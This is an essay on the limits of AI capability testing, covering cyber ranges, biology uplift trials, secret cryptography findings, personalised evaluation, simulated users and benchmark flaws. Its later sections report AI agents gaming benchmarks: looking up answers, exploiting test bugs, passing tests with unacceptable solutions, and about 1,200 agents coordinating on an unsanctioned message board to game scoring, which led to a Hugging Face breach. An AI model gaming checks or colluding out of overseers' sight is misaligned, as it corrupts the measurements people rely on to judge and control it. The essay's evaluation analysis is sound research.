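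Newer benchmarks cover more of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives a model software tools and tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models already match or exceed human experts on it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw laboratory data. Both show that ordinary benchmarks can test large parts of biology, but neither requires anyone to do hands-on laboratory work.

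### Simulated networks

Computer attacks are easier to imitate than biological ones, because a simulated network, called a cyber range, can run the same software as a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began building ranges because hacking puzzles test skills one at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

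AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for its hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. The two OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

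Several conditions made this easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not describe the versions that the public can use.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack.
- One security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates.
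- A set-up error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended.

The range was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and no old equipment. It's hard to know whether the lack of old equipment made the test easier or harder, since forgotten old machines are often the weakest part of a real company's network. AISI adds that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results. So the test shows that these models can compromise a small, well-secured network that nobody is actively defending, but not how likely they are to succeed against a company with a security team on duty.

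Some testers use real products instead of a simulated company. In the benchmark FrontierCyber, models attack real software and hardware, each with a concrete security goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra is clearly better than Sol, but the difficulty labels are poor predictors of how well models do. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A model that fails every elite challenge may therefore still be close to solving one.

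### No success in thirty attempts

Suppose a model tries a simulated attack 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30. The highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The true success rate could be nearly 10%. When every attempt fails, the upper limit on that rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. To bring the limit below 1%, the tester would need 299 attempts without a success. At $429 each, the median cost for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost about $128,000 for one model on one network.

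The limit matters because an attacker can often try again. With a true rate of 5%, a tester who makes 30 attempts has a 21% chance of seeing no success at all, while an attacker who makes 60 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one. (Defenders may of course notice the failures, which is one reason why a range without defenders is limited.)

Successes are subject to chance too. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts fit any true rate from about 7% to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, so its rate under those conditions is probably at least 78%. (The five hours in that headline can't be typical, since the median run took 15.4.)

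All these limits allow for bad luck but not for weak elicitation. Thirty failures set a limit on the success rate of one model with one set of instructions, one set of tools and one budget. If someone finds better instructions, that limit no longer applies. A tester can raise the budget step by step and see whether the success rate levels off. That would give some reassurance about larger budgets, but none about tools that nobody has built yet. Companies are therefore more comfortable saying that they can't rule an ability out than that a model lacks it. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk because early results were too strong.

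### Experts who probe the model

A specialist who talks to a model for several days can notice a wrong answer, rephrase the question and follow up on anything promising. This resembles what a skilled attacker would do much more closely than a fixed list of questions does, and it should reveal more of what the model can do.

But the verdict depends on which specialist tests the model. One virologist may get useful help where another gives up, and two who read the same reply may disagree about how much it would help a criminal. They usually can't publish the conversations that would settle the disagreement, because the most persuasive ones contain dangerous advice.

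The verdict also depends on how much time and access the testers get, so a report that finds little may reflect a rushed test. Some testers told Axios that they now have days instead of weeks before a release, and that they often share a single connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies give outside testers access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

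### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial compares people working with an AI model to people working without one. It is the most realistic of the substitutes because it includes the person, who may misunderstand good advice or follow bad advice.

Most trials on biological and similar weapons have been small or have stopped at written work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies with 8 to 153 participants. A laboratory study with 8 people found no evidence of uplift, and another with 10 found a trend but was too small to confirm it. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.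 Reflection wanted to know how much risk its release would add to a world that already had Kimi K3, so a tie would have meant that Beam added little risk, not that either model was harmless.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Three of the tasks formed the core of that process.

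All participants took a four-hour course on using AI. A random draw then gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions on how to reach them, had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who measured the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

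| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all five | not measured directly | not measured directly | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

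The first row is the main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance, and it shows no benefit from AI. But it rests on nine successes in total, so the interval is wide enough to include AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The estimate in the last row comes from a statistical model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. The model gives an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one registered in advance. The significant result for regular attenders also needs caution because it's one of many comparisons and leaves out people who dropped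 out after the draw. Overall, the results suggest that the models of mid-2025 helped these novices a little and probably didn't triple their chances.

This surprised many experts who had seen the models' scores on biology questions. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models badly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to examine. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone may not have helped.

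A third explanation is that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found this when they analysed the participants' conversations, and also found that models from 2026 were more accurate. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result is already out of date. A new trial would still have to show that novices can use the more accurate advice.

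The benefit seems to be much larger in work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices up to 13 hours for difficult biology problems from eight test sets. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two trials that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That's plausible, although the trials also differed in their participants and tasks.

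Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. An uplift trial measures a model together with its users, so if the users are still learning, it can miss much of the help the model would give a more skilled person. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The worst case may involve experts rather than novices, and according to METR's essay, trials with experts are likely to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The trials would also need closer oversight, because a team of experts with a good model might invent something dangerous.

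### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The standard formula for the number of people in each group shows why low success rates are such a problem:

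*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5% to 10%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

That is 860 people in all, more than five times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which would lower the figure to about 340 per group. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% would take only about 140 per group. But a model that doubled the number of people who can make a virus would already be alarming, and a trial of the usual size would probably miss that effect.

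The trial took a team of four over a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Money isn't the main obstacle, according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, and most of the cost was fixed. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests are still informative.

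Researchers could also get more information from each participant by choosing an easier task or counting the steps that people complete. More than half of each group succeeded at growing cells, so that task provided much better data than the full sequence. But the result then applies only to growing cells, which is a long way from making a weapon.

Even a large and clear effect would need interpreting. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The doubling is a judgement, but it makes sense that it is smaller than the uplift, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might stop many people who could do the rest.

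### Is hacking an exception?

Hacking seems to avoid many of these problems because a program can check whether an attack worked. On the Zero Energy range, the model had to obtain a particular secret, and nobody had to judge whether it had succeeded. Anyone with a copy of the range could run another model on it and compare the results.

This reply is good but incomplete. Hacking is probably the dangerous ability that benchmarks measure best, and the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on both Zero Energy and FrontierCyber is hard to explain except as a real gain. The remaining problems are mostly that a test range differs from a defended network and that testers may not elicit everything a model can do. Before the Zero Energy result, Armadin's co-founder David Slater told Axios that testers were "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.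 They are closer now, but a simulated company that nobody defends still differs from a real environment.

In biology, the reply holds for part of the work. Hong and colleagues measured success with instruments that counted living cells and the amount of virus produced, so the result hardly depended on who scored it. But the test took eight weeks. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that each test in biomedical research is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer, unlike in mathematics. Nobody is allowed to test the most important outcome, whether a new pathogen would spread among people.

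The reply applies least well to persuasion. Researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation with a model and compare them with a control group, and METR mentions large randomised trials of political persuasion in 2025. But this measures the average shift in opinion, and the same average can result from effects that differ greatly in danger. If a model moves 1,000 people by one point each on a 100-point scale, the average shift is one point. The average is the same if it moves ten people by 100 points and leaves the other 990 unchanged. Yet ten people converted to a violent cause may be far more dangerous than 1,000 people whose opinions changed slightly. Researchers can't ethically try to convert people to such a cause, so they have to test on milder topics and assume that the results carry over.

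### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy can keep outsiders from checking an ability that would otherwise be easy to check. Two cryptography announcements from 2026 show the difference secrecy makes.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could describe them openly and other cryptographers could examine them.

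In the second announcement, a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

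There are decent reasons to believe them. Two competitors report similar results, the US government referred to the discoveries in its announcement on 2 December, and both companies are moving their systems to newer cryptography years earlier than planned. But evidence that the weaknesses exist doesn't measure the models' ability. Outsiders don't know how serious the weaknesses are, how many attempts the models made, or how much of the work the researchers did themselves. Tao complained about much the same gaps in mathematics, but here the companies have a good reason for them. Outsiders also can't tell which company's model is better at finding such weaknesses, or whether a third company's model could do it too.

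The lack of detail caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the government tried to calm people down.

Secrecy also biases the public record, because public evidence of an ability is likely to become less complete as the ability becomes more dangerous. Anthropic published the July attacks because they threatened nothing in use, but the companies withheld the December findings because those affected cryptography in use. Anyone who judged the models only by published attacks would have missed the more serious results.

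Secret tests can still be useful to a small group of laboratories and agencies, which could share the hidden questions and get matching scores. US agencies have been working on classified benchmarks of this kind. Everyone else would have to trust the group, and people in other countries might not. Studies that use a harmless stand-in can be more open. Hong and colleagues' advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing their trial and approved publication.

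Some secrecy may be temporary. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, and publishing the weaknesses would do much less harm once most of the internet has followed. Until then, a company could post a digital fingerprint of its secret report, a short code that matches only that exact file. When it released the file, readers could confirm that nobody had changed it and cryptographers could check the findings, though the models that made them would probably be several generations old by then.

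## Tasks that belong to one person

Private information also makes some harmless abilities hard to test. Suppose Ruth asks a language model to draft a letter persuading her brother to agree to sell their late mother's house. They have barely spoken since the funeral, he owes her money, and he takes any mention of lawyers as a threat.

The task is personal for three reasons. It depends on facts that only a few people know. It arises only once, because Ruth can send only one first letter. And the draft succeeds only if Ruth is willing to sign it, whatever anyone else thinks. Correcting the spelling would involve the same private facts, but it wouldn't be personal in this sense, because any careful reader could check the result.

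### What a public test leaves out

To use Ruth's request in a benchmark, a test author would have to publish it. Ruth doesn't want strangers to read about the debt, so the author cuts the request down to "Write a tactful letter to an estranged brother about selling a house." A model could score well with a warm letter about childhood summers in that house, which might be the worst thing Ruth could send. The author could instead invent a brother with a full history, but then nobody is in Ruth's position, and graders can check only whether the letter fits the description.

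Ruth doesn't know all her requirements beforehand either. She may not realise that the word "fair" will start an argument until she sees it in a draft. A scoring rule fixed before the test can't include a criterion she discovers by reading the output.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues show how much the missing context can matter in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026). They had a language model rewrite standard programming questions for four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. AI judges then compared pairs of models from each user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original questions and 77% on the personalised ones. For the advanced developer, GPT-5.1's win rate fell from 91% to 58%. Neutral rewordings of the original questions left the 3% and 91% figures almost unchanged.

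The flips probably happened because GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers, while GPT-OSS-20B explains things like a tutor. Nothing in the original questions indicated that the reader was a beginner. But the flips may also partly reflect the AI judges' preferences. Six graduate students mostly agreed with the judges on the original questions, but the check on personalised questions was small and inconclusive.

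### One person's ranking and everyone's

Without a test that fits, Ruth might choose the model at the top of a public ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), Gârbacea, Wang and Tan compared a ranking pooled from many users' votes with the rankings of individual users. They ranked the models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a user's ranking matched the pooled one, and 0 that the two were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after every vote, and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method. The researchers conclude that pooled rankings fail most users.

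The data are too thin for that conclusion. Users submitted 59 queries on average and there were 20 models, so a typical user voted on each model about six times. With six votes, chance alone gives a model's share of wins a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points (√(0.25/6) ≈ 0.20). Suppose that the models' true shares have a standard deviation of 15 points and that all users have identical tastes. The expected correlation between one user's results and the true ones is still only

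15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6.

For a user with 25 votes, the same calculation gives about 0.43. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore be noise.

The 0.04 figure is weaker evidence still. Both methods used the same votes, so any agreement found in the Elo ratings must be present in those votes. The Bradley–Terry method handles sparse votes badly. For instance, if a model wins all of its few comparisons, its best-fitting rating is infinitely high. A better test would set aside half of each user's votes and check whether a ranking built from the other half predicts them better than the pooled ranking does.

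In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) also found contradictory preferences in data covering more than 10,000 subjective queries. They trained a small model to rank chatbots by whatever preference a user states, and opposite preferences produced strongly opposed rankings. Such a ranking helps people who can say what they want. Ruth could ask for brevity, but she would struggle to describe how to talk to her brother.

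### Tests that people run for themselves

Many people test models informally on their own work. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and 82% had done so. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came from social media and used AI heavily, so other people may do this less.

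One option is a private set of test questions. Ruth could keep five letters she wrote to relatives, with notes on the circumstances, and ask each new model to write its own versions from the notes. Developers can't train on the questions if she keeps them off the web and uses a service that doesn't train on her conversations. She also already knows what she wanted each letter to do. An organisation can do the same on a larger scale. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

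Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, recommends that people keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do for them, and retry those tasks whenever a new model comes out (quoted in Willison, 2024). His example in July 2024 was inventing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. The list focuses on tasks where a new model is most likely to make a practical difference.

But a single success can be luck, so Ruth should repeat a task a few times before crossing it off. If three successive models each have a 30% chance of completing a task, the chance that at least one succeeds on its only try is 66%. The list also contains only past failures, so it won't help her notice if a new model is worse at something the old one did well.

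To compare two models fairly, Ruth can give both the same notes and have a friend remove the models' names and shuffle the drafts. Suppose she prefers model A's draft in 8 of 10 comparisons. If she had no preference, each choice would be like a coin toss, and A would win at least eight times with probability (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%. An equally lopsided result for model B would also have suggested a preference, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.11. She would need 9 out of 10 to meet the usual 5% standard (p ≈ 0.02).

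| How often she would prefer A in the long run | Chance that A wins at least 9 of 10 | Comparisons needed for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | about 200 |
| 70% | 15% | about 50 |
| 80% | 38% | about 20 |
| 90% | 74% | about 12 |

Ten comparisons can therefore detect only a very large difference. Few people write 50 difficult letters, and by the time Ruth had written them, both models would be out of date.

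Still, if the models cost the same, Ruth only needs to know which one is more likely to suit her. If she initially considered every long-run win rate for A from 0% to 100% equally likely, then after 8 wins in 10 she should be about 97% sure that she prefers A more often than not. That is a good reason for her to choose A, but it isn't much of a reason for anyone else to.

### When users misjudge the benefit

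Ruth may like a draft that doesn't help her. She will find out how her brother reacts to the letter she sends, but never how he would have reacted to the draft she didn't send. When people do a task repeatedly, researchers can measure the benefit separately from what users believe about it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial in which sixteen programmers picked 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%.

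The programmers were wrong about their speed, even though they knew the projects well and had just done the work. A person who compares models by how fast the work feels could easily make the same mistake. The programmers may still have had good reasons to like the tools, for example if the tools made the work less tiring.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

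| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, from the original group (10 people) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, newly recruited (47 people) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held some tasks back because they might have had to do them without AI. Leaving out such tasks can hide a real benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on three and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but if the developer holds back those three, the measured saving is zero. Developers who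 ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Asking people directly avoids these problems, but their beliefs may again differ from what measurement would show. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed with AI and a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement.

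In a newer study design, nobody has to work without AI. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants got either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 at random and spent eight hours making the same training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes the result weak evidence about a programmer whose own work is different.

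### Strangers as judges of personalised answers

Researchers also test how well models adapt to individuals, but usually without involving those individuals. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), Balepur, Hamada and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 language technology conference and found that only two included studies with real end users.

They built a tool that writes research reports tailored to the reader, and tested it with invented users and AI graders. It beat every rival on three of five measures. Next, 21 computer scientists each tried it for 90 minutes, using their own questions and papers that interested them. The scientists were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of flaw that the automatic measures had missed. For example, the tool overstated what a user's papers had in common,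 or suggested changes that narrowed the report too much.

Balepur and colleagues also asked four AI graders to predict which outputs the users had disliked. Each disliked output came with two that the same user had liked, so a grader that always guessed "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the four was reliably more accurate than that.

Real conversations are better test material than invented users, but somebody still has to judge the answers. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), Zhang, Liu and August collected 550 conversations from 50 real users. Models often inferred too much from them, for example that someone was learning French because of one translation request. Human annotators considered about 20% of the facts about a user relevant to a new question, while models picked 40% to 60%. Even when the models received only the relevant facts, the annotators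 found 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones.

AI graders rated the same answers more generously than the human annotators did, and the best grader's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings. The three annotators, none of whom was the person the answer was for, gave ratings that had a correlation of just 0.33 with one another, so the best AI grader may be about as good a guide as another stranger. Zhang and colleagues say that ideally the person the answer was for would judge it.

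Strangers do better when the record clearly shows the mistake. *PersEvalBench* (2026) asks judges to spot answers that make too little use of what is known about a person. People recognised 94.4% of these errors on a shared set of 100 scenarios, compared with 63.9% for the best AI grader reported. Ruth's friend could see that a draft had ignored the notes about lawyers, but probably couldn't tell whether it sounded like Ruth.

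### Simulated users

Many tasks take a whole conversation, so testers often have a language model play the user. Two studies compared simulated customers with human ones on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests under company rules.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators do the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small experiment, the researchers instructed one simulator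 to act more like the real customers, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the simulator could move the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. They also sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, and compared those rates with its success rates with real people in the United States. The average gap was 15.1 percentage points. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a test with simulated users can be much less accurate for some groups than for others.

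The agent's success rates with the simulator were too low on some tasks and too high on others. On tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Part of this pattern may be chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time.

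A simulator could also match the average customer without behaving like the unusual ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore groups behaviours into clusters and compares their distribution among real and simulated users. This is a better check for anyone whose needs are far from average. But even the people in the two τ-bench studies were playing customers from written instructions. Nobody has written such instructions for Ruth, so she would be harder to simulate.

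### Tests built from a user's own rules

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues want users to specify their own constraints and generate tests from them. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) calls for a new profession, "model metrology", to build the tools. The users they have in mind are mainly businesses that build products on a language model. Their main example is a chatbot that promised an Air Canada customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian court held the airline liable. A high score on general benchmarks would not have warned the airline, but a test based on its own policy could have:

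1. The airline lists its rules, such as never promising a discount outside the policy.
2. A second language model plays difficult customers, such as a child playing a prank, a panicked traveller or someone fishing for a large discount.
3. A program checks the chatbot's replies against the rules.

The test uses new conversations each time, so a model can't memorise them. The airline can use it to compare several models without having to publish its rules. The test suits services where an expert can write down what the system must not do and a program can recognise a violation. Banks and insurers could presumably use it too.

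The studies of simulated customers give some reason for caution, because a simulator that is too cooperative may never put the chatbot under the kind of pressure that makes it break a rule. Simulating difficult customers should help, but the airline would still need to compare them with real ones. Saxon and colleagues also accept that tests of this kind eventually become less useful as developers learn to exploit quirks in the simulation.

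Following the rules is also different from satisfying the customer. τ-bench checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Zhou and colleagues found that participants considered 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, and 33% of the officially successful ones failures or only partial successes. The participants weren't necessarily right, since a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. An airline needs to know both whether its chatbot followed the rules and whether customers got what they came for.

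Saxon and colleagues say that the target of general-purpose chat is human preference, which rules don't capture. Ruth could write a few rules: fewer than 300 words, no mention of the debt or of lawyers, and a request for a phone call. A program or a careful friend could reject drafts that broke them. Ruth would still have to read the remaining drafts and decide whether she could send any.

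## Long real-world tasks and the close study of a few runs

Ruth can judge a one-page letter in a few minutes, but much paid work takes days or weeks and depends on websites, customers and colleagues that a test author doesn't control. To benchmark such work, the author has to cut it down to a task that runs on a closed system and can be scored by a program. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this can make scores too high in some ways and too low in others.

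### Scores that are too high

Building a benchmark requires an exact definition of success and a program that checks for it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, requires the same two things, so a finished benchmark is close to a finished training exercise. Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform.

Developers can do this without the test questions by training on tasks of the same kind. The model may then get better at those tasks without getting much better at the job they came from. Kapoor and colleagues mention multiple-choice medical questions, where always guessing raises the score. If a model doesn't know 40 answers out of 100 and each question has four options, guessing adds about ten marks, but guessing the same way in a clinic would produce about 30 confident mistakes.

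This argument explains how a model's score can differ from its ability, but not by how much. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that models can solve problems well beyond those they practised on, at least when a program can check the answer. It's less clear how far the gains carry over to work that no program can check.

A model can also score well without doing the task. Researchers have caught agents looking up answers online and exploiting bugs in tests. Many solutions to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, pass its tests even though the software's maintainers would reject them.

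*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) audits 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. One task requires an agent to copy a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the agent's script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list, so a script that uploaded invented users would pass. In 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could alter the data and still pass every test. The audit does not show that any model has done this.

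One extra check caught the altered scripts that Hua and colleagues tried on the user list. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that many flaws go unnoticed until a more capable model finds them. The benchmark's author then has to correct it and rerun all the older models, or give up comparing them with newer ones.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives some background to the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, around 1,200 agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, which led to the breach.

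### Scores that are too low

An agent may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A shopping site may show it a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) or cut it off for sending too many requests. If 30 of 100 sites block an agent that could otherwise complete every purchase, it scores 70%. An ordinary user would solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, but nobody can be there to do that during hundreds of automated runs.

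Long tasks are also expensive. One experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe cost about $20,000, so a benchmark of 200 such tasks would cost about $4 million for each model. Benchmark authors therefore keep tasks short and spending low, which can hide what a model would achieve with a larger budget.

Even a perfect benchmark would measure average performance. A government that wants early warning needs to know the best a model can do with plenty of money and some help, because what is possible today at great expense may soon be cheap and common.

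There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Their size depends on the task, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct a score.

### Authority, incentives and other people

When test designers simplify a task, they usually remove the coworkers involved in it. Barres and colleagues give the example of working out some employees' official service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer can depend on information from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, and some of the information may be confidential.

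The researchers looked for six features of organisational work in 522 prominent benchmarks taken from public indices, leading conferences and AI companies' own reports. They said a benchmark claims a feature if its tasks, environment or grading include it, and measures the feature if its results show separately how well models cope with it. For comparison, they examined 523 conference papers on benchmarks about organisations or games.

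| | Prominent benchmarks (522) | Organisational and game-based benchmarks (523) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim authority (who may decide or approve) | 27 (5%) | 86 (16%) |
| Claim incentives (whether people want the same things) | 44 (8%) | 194 (37%) |
| Claim information that is scattered, contradictory or unwritten | 66 (13%) | 272 (52%) |
| Claim dependence on other people's tasks | 19 (4%) | 165 (32%) |
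| Claim timing (deadlines, waiting, order) | 34 (7%) | 176 (34%) |
| Claim conditions that change during the work | 45 (9%) | 179 (34%) |
| Claim at least one feature | 118 (23%) | 402 (77%) |
| Measure at least one feature | 81 (16%) | 300 (57%) |

Even benchmarks presented as having a feature tend to cover little of it. In 11 of the 27 benchmarks with authority, the agent only has to follow a written policy. Only four of the 522 benchmarks include knowledge that colleagues hold. GDPval, a well-known test built from professional work, is not presented as having any of the six features, because the agent works alone and gets its materials at the start.

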